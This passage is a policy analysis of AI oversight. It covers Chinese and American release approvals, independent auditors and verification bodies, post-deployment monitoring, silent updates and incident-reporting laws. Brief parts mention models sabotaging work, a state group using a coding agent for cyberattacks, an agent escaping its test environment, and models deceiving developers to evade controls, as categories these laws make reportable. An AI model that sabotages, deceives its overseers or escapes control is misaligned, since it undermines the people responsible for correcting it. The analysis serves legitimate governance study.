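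The criteria can also be less clear in practice than on paper. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in July 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked its peers, made some guesses and passed on the second attempt, after months. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that officials keep some discretion even when pass rates are published.

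Still, many services pass. The CAC counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them completed that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It does not publish how many services it turned away, so these figures don't show how hard it is to pass.

One reason for calling the Chinese process a filing is that the Administrative Licensing Law generally does not let ministries create licences through their own rules, such as the Interim Measures. A formal licence would have needed a law or a decision from a higher authority. In both countries, officials gained control over releases under rules that do not use the word "licence".

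### How the two compare

| | United States, June to September 2026 | China's filing for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None; the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished | Detailed standard for content, with pass rates |
| Time limits | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; none for later stages | 30 working days for filing an algorithm; none in the generative AI measures |
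| Appeal | No rights under the order; narrow court review of export controls | No special procedure; general administrative review and lawsuits |
| Coverage | Models that officials single out | Public services that can influence opinion |
| Scope for political use | Officials can favour or punish a company without giving reasons | Political censorship is one of the criteria |

China's system is more predictable for a company that wants to launch an ordinary chatbot. The company knows that it must file, which documents to prepare and roughly what the tests will look like. An American developer in June 2026 knew none of this, although the uncertainty affected far fewer developers in the United States.

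Appeals are weak in both countries. A Chinese company can in principle ask for a review or sue under general administrative law, but it will need the same regulator's approval for its next model. American courts are much more independent, and American companies do sue the government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Defense Department. But a lawsuit helps less when a product loses its lead over competitors within months.

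The two countries face different political risks. In China, the government openly decides which political content a model may produce, and clearer procedures would only make the censorship more consistent. In the United States, a written rule of this kind would probably violate the First Amendment. The greater danger there is that officials make an unwritten demand in private talks, which no court would review and which a company might accept to get its model released.

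## Independent auditors and verification bodies

The American officials who delayed Fable and GPT-5.6 published neither their criteria nor their test results. Many lawmakers would rather have private auditors do the checks, with their duties set in advance by law and at least part of their findings published by the auditors themselves. This would bring in expertise that most governments lack. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

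### Following the plan and having a good plan

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety plan. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the plan and the company's other precautions make the risk low enough. Suppose a developer's plan promises two weeks of hacking tests before each release. A compliance auditor would look for the logs and dates and pass a company that tested for two weeks. An adequacy assessor would also have to decide whether two weeks is long enough and whether the tests could have found a dangerous ability.

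Compliance audits are cheaper and less open to dispute, but they reward companies that promise little, because a vague plan is easier to comply with than a strict one.

The FRONTIER Act uses both kinds of check. Large developers must have a yearly compliance audit, and very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge adequacy. The compliance auditor needs relevant experience but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems, but may restrict copying and even note-taking.

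Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late if events are not recorded as they happen. This objection applies most strongly to the yearly audit, because an auditor who arrives months after a release decision will struggle to reconstruct it from documents written later.

### An IVO from licence to referral

An organisation that wants to be an IVO would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The sponsors' June draft had given this job to CAISI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date and prescribe corrections, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent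 of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has capacity to take on a client. Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it uses all 180 days, a developer cannot be required to have an IVO until about 18 months after the bill becomes law.

Once hired, the IVO can ask for unredacted records and for access to staff and systems. The company may impose only narrow security rules that protect its business secrets. The IVO must report any serious limit on what it could see, and a company that refuses access risks a fine of up to $1 million a day.

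The IVO then judges whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Let B be the anticipated benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. On the simplest reading, the company passes if

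B > p × L

A hypothetical model has anticipated benefits of $20 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. An IVO that estimates the probability of catastrophe at 0.5 percent calculates an expected loss of $5 billion and passes the company. Another IVO that estimates it at 5 percent calculates an expected loss of $50 billion and finds the company's precautions inadequate. The break-even probability is 2 percent, and no existing test can reliably show whether a model's risk is above or below that. The IVO also has to estimate the benefits, for which it will depend heavily on the company's forecasts.

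The definition has another flaw, which better estimates would not fix. Suppose everyone agrees that the probability is 1 percent, so the expected loss is $10 billion and the company passes. A further $1 billion safeguard would cut the probability to 0.1 percent and the expected loss to $1 billion. The IVO could not call this safeguard necessary, even though it would prevent $9 billion in expected losses, because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. It would be better to require companies to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

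The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company cannot edit unfavourable findings before the government sees them. The company has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report.

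An IVO cannot block a release or order a correction. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides whether to issue an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes that finding, so no deadline applies while it is still deciding.

A serious weakness that isn't yet an imminent danger is harder to deal with. The bill fines companies that don't hire an IVO, grant access or file reports, but it sets no clear penalty for a company that reports honestly that it will not fix a problem. Commerce could require some corrections through its rules. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for more government tools to make companies close such gaps early. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised a similar concern about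 testing in general, saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Illinois and California

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported, on 6 July 2026. Yearly compliance audits start in 2028 and will examine whether each company followed its safety plan.

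It's not clear who will do this work. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, points out that the law requires auditors to be competent and to share no financial interests with the developers they audit, but creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board. Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written plan but have little experience with frontier models. Specialist laboratories have that experience, but they mostly test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit.

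California has chosen to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, from January 2029 AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for its subject at the audited company. Organisations that want a stronger credential can apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs) under SB 813.

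A company may still want an audit, because it can help reduce the company's legal liability for harm. But this does not necessarily give the company a reason to choose a strict auditor.

| Scheme | Who must use it | What the auditor judges | Who may do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Large developers, every year | Whether the company followed its plan | A competent third party; no licence |
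| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Very large developers, with reports at least every six months | Whether the company's precautions are adequate | A body with a federal licence |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers, every year from 2028 | Whether the company followed its plan | A competent third party; no licence |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Whether internal controls meet state law | A registered auditor; IVO status optional |

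Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that she has also pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. Her law bars auditors with outside interests that would impair their judgement, but companies still pay the auditors who assess them.

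### The promises of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let third-party evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported.

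An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a yearly auditor would miss, such as a safeguard that engineers switch off for a week during training. The evaluator would also see how the company uses a model before release, a period that several laws barely cover. But people who share an office for months tend to become friends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each one may stay at one plant. Its inspectors are also government employees, so they can report a problem without risking a contract.

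Little has become public since then about how the companies are carrying out these promises. It matters a great deal whether an embedded evaluator may publish findings without the company's consent, and whether the company may end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. An auditor argued in a November commentary for Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that the accord still needs rules for auditors. Without such rules, careless auditors could undercut careful ones.

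The clearest follow-up has come from California, where Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that brought forward some deadlines in the two audit laws by about a year. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies building the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

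OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. The July text requires continuing assessment and timely access, but an IVO could do this work from its own offices. Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as embedding outside evaluators in frontier laboratories, which goes further than the text requires.

### Regulatory markets

The IVO model resembles a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators that can show they will achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of them but could choose which. The private regulators would compete to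 find cheaper and better ways to reach the outcome, and the government would revoke the licences of those that fall short.

Self-driving cars are an easy case. A government could set a maximum rate of serious accidents per million miles and let private regulators decide how to achieve it. One might inspect the software, while another might monitor the cars on the road. After a year, accident records would show which had succeeded.

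Supporters of the FRONTIER Act rely on the same reasoning. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the market to attract former laboratory engineers and insurance experts. He argues that developers will avoid an IVO that is slow, incompetent or expensive, and that Commerce will revoke the licence of a careless one.

The comparison with cars fails because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a strict IVO's client has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax IVO's client has a 1 percent chance. After five years, the strict IVO has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record, and the lax one has a 95 percent chance (0.99^5 ≈ 0.95), so their records will very likely look the same. The government therefore has to judge the IVOs' methods rather than their results, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to replace.

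King is probably right that developers will avoid slow and incompetent IVOs. But they may also avoid strict ones, and the only reason he gives why they wouldn't is the threat to the licence.

### Whether auditors go easy on their clients

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to have a private environmental audit each year, and the plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once:

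- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of their readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants responded to the more honest auditing by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the control group, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

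Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old system failed because of its incentives, and that better-qualified auditors alone would not have fixed it. But because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the new payment method or the repeat measurements.

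Other industries show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the auditors at random. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie studied a natural experiment from the 1970s, when Moody's began charging bond issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's did. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974.

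Competition among auditors can make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests and found that garages with more local competitors passed cars more often. Garages that failed a car were also more likely to lose the customer when there were other garages nearby. A regulatory market in which developers choose their regulator could create the same incentive to be lenient.

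Auditors' familiarity with a site also seems to affect what they report, which is relevant to embedded evaluators. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit.

Some evidence suggests that supervising auditors can help even when their clients still pay them. American regulators inspect firms that audit listed companies, including many foreign firms, but some countries refused to let the inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors open to inspection were more likely than other foreign auditors to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls.

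The FRONTIER Act has several protections of this kind. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated measurements. An IVO must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, although some might list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs are independent.

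But the bill also largely removes a common reason for auditors to be careful, which is the risk of being sued. Victims of a catastrophe can sue the IVO only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and they need clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without this immunity, since one claim could bankrupt them. But the immunity means that almost all the pressure on a careless IVO has to come from the Under Secretary.

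### Assigning auditors

The July bill lets the developer choose its IVO, as King notes. This seems the most dangerous part of the old Gujarat system to copy. Every IVO would know that a developer that disliked its report could look for a more agreeable IVO next time.

Trahan's revision could change this, but its full text has not yet appeared, and Lau and colleagues mention no change in who selects or pays the IVO. If the final text has the government assign IVOs, an IVO would no longer need to please a client to win its next contract, which would answer much of the objection. Guaranteed access would add less, since the July text already entitles IVOs to unredacted records and sets fines for companies that withhold them. It would help more with the yearly compliance audits, where the company can restrict what an auditor writes down.

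Under assignment alone, the developer would still pay the IVO directly and could dispute bills or delay payment. Commerce could instead collect a fee from each very large developer and pay the IVOs at a fixed rate, as the researchers in Gujarat did. The July bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them.

Random assignment also works less well with few participants. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but only a handful of companies are likely to count as very large developers. If only two or three IVOs have licences, each will deal with the same companies repeatedly, whoever assigns them, and may hope to get other work from those companies. The licensing rules would therefore also have to restrict consulting work and job offers.

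Under the July text, a very large developer that could not find an IVO would face daily fines starting a year after the first suitable licence, even if the only suitable IVO were already busy. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that too few assessors could have the same effect as a ban, but this overstates the danger because an IVO cannot refuse a release under that text. Representative Josh Gottheimer would have the government review the most advanced models itself rather than rely mainly on private assessors. This would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but the government would have to recruit the experts that IVOs are meant to supply.

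Utah lawmakers are considering the same conflict of interest as they work on a state law, according to Keith. At the panel she reported on, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said lawmakers must first decide what an AI audit would measure, and suggested drawing on international standards bodies. The difficulty of deciding what to measure limits how much can be learned from Gujarat, where an engineer could repeat a measurement and show that an auditor had lied. If two IVOs disagree about whether a risk is 1 percent or 3 percent, both may be honest, and it will be much harder to show that one of them went easy on its client.

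## Monitoring AI systems after release

An auditor's report describes a system at the time of the audit. After release, customers find uses that nobody tested, programmers connect the model to new tools, and the developer keeps changing it. Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to collect data on how people use a released system, how it behaves and what harm it does. Without this data, neither the developer nor the regulator can tell whether the auditor's findings still hold.

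### Why testing can't end at release

Ziosi and colleagues list prompting, added tools and other connected software among the things that change what a frontier model can do. For example, a model that only writes text can explain how to make a bank transfer, but if a customer connects it to a bank account, it can make the transfer itself.

Failures too rare to show up in tests can happen often once many people use a model. If a model fails dangerously in one of every million conversations and customers hold 50 million conversations a day, it will fail about 50 times a day.

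Finding those 50 conversations is hard, even for a company that scans every conversation. Suppose an automated monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous failures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. Each day it will flag 45 of the failures and about 50,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. The company could add a second, more expensive check, or it could make the monitor less sensitive, but then it would miss more failures. A regulator therefore learns little from a promise to monitor all traffic unless the company also discloses the monitor's error rates and what happens after a flag.

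### The data and who holds it

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide the useful data into three kinds.

| Data | Who usually holds it | What a government could request | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and use of models | Model hosts, whose servers run the model | Volume of use by industry or region | May reveal business opportunities to competitors |
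| Use of applications | Companies that build products on the model | Purposes of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs; access to tools; chat logs, with users' consent | Privacy; users who consent may not be typical |
| Impacts and incidents | Often outside observers, though companies hold figures on misuse | Declined requests, closed accounts, reports of harm | Companies that must report misuse have a reason to detect less of it |

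A company may hold most of this data or very little, depending on whether it develops the model, hosts it or runs the application. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. When Duolingo built a language-learning product on GPT-4, Duolingo received the learners' data as the application's developer. OpenAI also processed that data as the host, but application developers and users often expect a host not to look at it. Mistral Large, a model developed by Mistral, can run on Microsoft's servers, in which case Microsoft is the host.

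Stein and colleagues call their approach "interconnected" because each kind of data is much more useful when combined with the others. Suppose 200 employers screen job applicants with products built on the same model, and the model underrates people with certain names. Each employer might receive one or two complaints and treat them as isolated. An official who could match the complaints to records of which model each employer used would see the common cause.

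Companies already collect some of the data for billing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Google all count the tokens that customers send and receive, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Reporting total volumes to a government would therefore cost them little. But token counts measure how much people use a model and show almost nothing about what they use it for, such as whether they are writing a novel or a computer virus.

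### What regulators can demand today

American officials have little power to demand any of this. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but it doesn't require data on how customers use the models. The federal executive order of June 2026 concerns access before release. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments extend their voluntary testing agreements to cover post-release data. They warn that this could give officials a skewed picture, because the companies on the best terms with government would share the most. Britain's statistics office, which can legally require businesses to answer surveys, offers a compulsory model from another field.

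European officials gained much stronger powers in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most AI systems whose provider, like ChatGPT's, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to give access to a system, explain it, and preserve data that might otherwise be lost. Its officials can also inspect premises and copy records. A company that obstructs them may face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover.

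These powers let the AI Office check compliance but don't give it a regular supply of data. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the AI Act relies mostly on reporting before a product reaches the market, and that the periodic updates it requires afterwards may not let regulators follow what AI agents are doing. An agent can take thousands of actions between two reports. The paper recommends ongoing visibility into agents' behaviour, which would require better technical methods as well as better law.

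### Article 72 and its start date

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. According to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, a provider must follow a written plan, actively collect and analyse performance data, and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. Much of the data would come from the organisations that use the system, but police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data, which leaves a gap in the monitoring of systems whose mistakes can deprive people of their freedom.

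Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but Article 72 is in a different chapter, so the postponement does not cover it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the general start date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the duty as in force since August for AI in several kinds of regulated product.

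The duty probably has little effect yet. A provider must monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to most high-risk systems already on the market on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that went on sale in 2026 and whose design never changes significantly could stay outside Article 72 indefinitely, unless the provider intended it for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, so few companies are likely to have finished their plans before then.

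### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out.

The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose systemic risk. Signatories promise to keep gathering evidence about such a model after release, for example from user feedback, reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws. They also promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model. This access generally covers the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory must normally update its report to the AI Office on its most capable models at least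 every six months.

The promise of access is the most valuable part, because outside researchers can look for problems that the company would rather not find. But the code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, so a company could choose a few friendly ones.

### What developers publish

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in 2024, covering government-linked hackers and covert influence campaigns. Anthropic publishes similar reports. In November 2025 it said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a campaign against about 30 organisations, and that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its own service, which is good evidence that monitoring can catch serious misuse.

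These reports can't show how much misuse the companies miss. Each company decides which cases to describe and rarely gives the figures needed to calculate a rate, so a year with more reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, has separate indicators for usage data and for monitoring after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that post-deployment disclosure was one of the weakest areas across the companies in that index.

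Companies publish less about agents that work for their own staff. OpenAI's replay of employee tasks with GPT-6 Astra gives some of the best figures, but a simulation can't replace a regular count of what current agents do on the company's real systems. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, including inside the company. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR's outside review of the report makes this conclusion more credible, though METR depended on Anthropic for much of the evidence.

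### When the product changes without notice

A developer can change a released system without altering the model's weights. It might rewrite the instructions that accompany every request, adjust a safety classifier, add a search tool or send some requests to a cheaper model. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a "silent update" if it materially affects users and the developer doesn't disclose it.

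In a study of nine developers that offer their models through an online interface, all nine gave their models dated or numbered names, and most published detailed safety results. But none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. One reason is that many customers use a general name, which the company can reassign to a new version. DeepSeek, for example, has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. Only two of the nine companies published a central list of the current version behind each general name.

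One person did the scoring in Abraham and Bucknall's study, although a co-author checked the evidence. The study used only public information, so it shows that outsiders can't verify the match, but not how often companies make harmful changes in secret. An official who can inspect a company's internal records could check the match for a particular model. Six of the nine companies also had terms of service that restrict or may discourage independent testing.

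### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The FDA has faced the same problem with medical software. Requiring a new application for every update would lead companies to leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork, but if no update needed one, the product in use would soon differ from the one the FDA had approved. In December 2022 Congress endorsed a compromise called a "predetermined change control plan". When the manufacturer first applies, it describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

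A hypothetical program examines chest X-rays of adults and moves those that show a suspected collapsed lung to the top of a radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the company to retrain the program on images from new brands of scanner. Each new version must find at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images, correctly pass at least 88 percent of healthy lungs, and do no worse than the old version for any age group or either sex.

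A year later, the company retrains the program for a new scanner. The new version finds 94 percent of collapsed lungs, correctly identifies 90 percent of healthy ones and meets the condition for each group. The plan covers this change, so the company records the results, updates the instructions and releases the new version. If it had found only 90 percent of collapsed lungs, the company could not have released it under the plan, even though retraining is a permitted change.

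The company next wants to offer the program for children. Children's chests look different from adults', and the plan covers only adults, so the company needs a new authorisation however well the program scores.

The FDA also has to check that the tests can support the conclusion. If the test set contains only 200 images of collapsed lungs, a result of 94 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the program's real performance could be below the required 92 percent.

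This approach is harder to apply to a frontier model, which has no single intended use and no short list of results that matter. A plan could still allow small updates as long as the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities stay below a set level, and require a new review before the developer adds a powerful tool. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar scheme, in which a company would have to disclose a change or repeat its tests if the model gained new capabilities, its behaviour drifted, or the company replaced an important component.

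Any such plan should let developers strengthen safeguards immediately. A rule requiring new approval would have delayed Anthropic's new classifier for Fable, for example. But developers should still have to report these changes, because even a safety improvement can make a product worse for some users, as that classifier did by causing more false alarms.

### How well monitoring of medical AI works

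The record for medical devices is mixed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Branden Lee and colleagues, examined 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (about 6 percent). Around 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These faults were evidently noticed and acted on, but the number of early recalls also suggests that the checks before sale missed problems that ordinary use soon revealed. The recall count doesn't show how many faulty devices are still in use.

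In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues examined the FDA's main database of reports about harm and malfunctions and concluded that it was insufficient for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective. The database works best when a particular device visibly breaks, but an AI program can gradually become less accurate as a hospital's patients or equipment change. If the program overlooks a tumour and the doctor does too, nobody may realise there is anything to report.

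Active checking can find problems that reports miss. In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues compared the warnings from a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The program missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. The study shows that outsiders with access to patient outcomes can discover a serious weakness years after hospitals start using a product. It isn't evidence about the FDA's own monitoring, because the FDA had not cleared the program.

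The researchers could do this because medical records eventually showed who had sepsis. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends extending monitoring to patients' outcomes for much the same reason. It proposes that developers watch for changes in the system while hospitals check how the system affects their work, but it warns that organisations keep their data in separate stores that are hard to combine. Frontier developers have a bigger problem because they seldom learn what happened after a conversation ended. They can see that someone asked about a chemical, but not whether that person was a student or went on to make a weapon.

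### What monitoring cannot see

Chat logs would be the most informative data for a regulator but also the most intrusive, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Stein and colleagues recommend automated analysis, removal of personal details and as few human readers as possible. Summaries protect users better than full logs, but they can leave out the unusual conversation that an investigator needs. Under some contracts with business customers, the developer doesn't keep their prompts. This protects the customers' secrets but leaves little to examine after an incident.

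Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A table of usage by industry would show competitors where to find customers, and details of how criminals evaded a safeguard would help other criminals. A regulator can receive this information in confidence, but Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality can set commercial interests against public safety. Publishing totals after a delay would let outsiders check the regulator's work with much less commercial harm.

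A developer sees even less of how a model is used when customers run it themselves. If they rent servers from a cloud company, that company could report how much computing they use, though it may know little about the purpose. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run a private copy of an open-weight model, and neither the developer nor a cloud company receives any record of it. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one download could serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

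Governments can still look for the effects of open-weight models, for instance in reports of fraud, cyberattacks and other harm. Stein and colleagues also recommend watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI output, but these work less well for open-weight models because a user who controls the model can often remove them.

One advantage of open weights for monitoring is that a downloaded model can't change silently. An outsider can use the file's digital fingerprint to confirm that it is the version the developer tested, and can repeat the tests years later. If those tests reveal a danger, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who downloaded the old one to misuse it have no reason to switch.

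## Reporting incidents and near misses

Developers often learn of AI incidents before anyone in government does, such as when a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers or an agent gets out of its test environment. Incident-reporting rules require the developer to tell an official within a set time, who can then warn other companies, look for the same fault elsewhere or restrict the model. Most AI rules don't cover near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, although aviation has learned a great deal from them.

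### Five rules compared

The table covers two state laws, the EU AI Act and two federal bills. The state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The federal bills, both from the US House of Representatives, are the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

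| Law or bill | What counts | Deadline and start of the clock | Who receives the report | What officials release | Protection for employees who report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Access to weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yes, for staff who work on these risks |
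| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from deciding that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly anonymised summary to state leaders from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (in force) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days from awareness | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No public report required | EU whistleblower law |
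| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Attempts to evade control; theft of weights; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | The Secretary of Commerce | Nothing to the public; congressional leaders are told | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Any unauthorised access to weights; any loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in | Yearly anonymised summary to Congress and the president from 2028 | None |

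California, New York and the FRONTIER Act require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### What counts as an incident

Laws in California and New York require developers to report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group copied a frontier model and sold it, the developer would have no duty under either law to tell the state until someone was hurt. Both laws also require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and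 shows a materially higher risk of a catastrophe.

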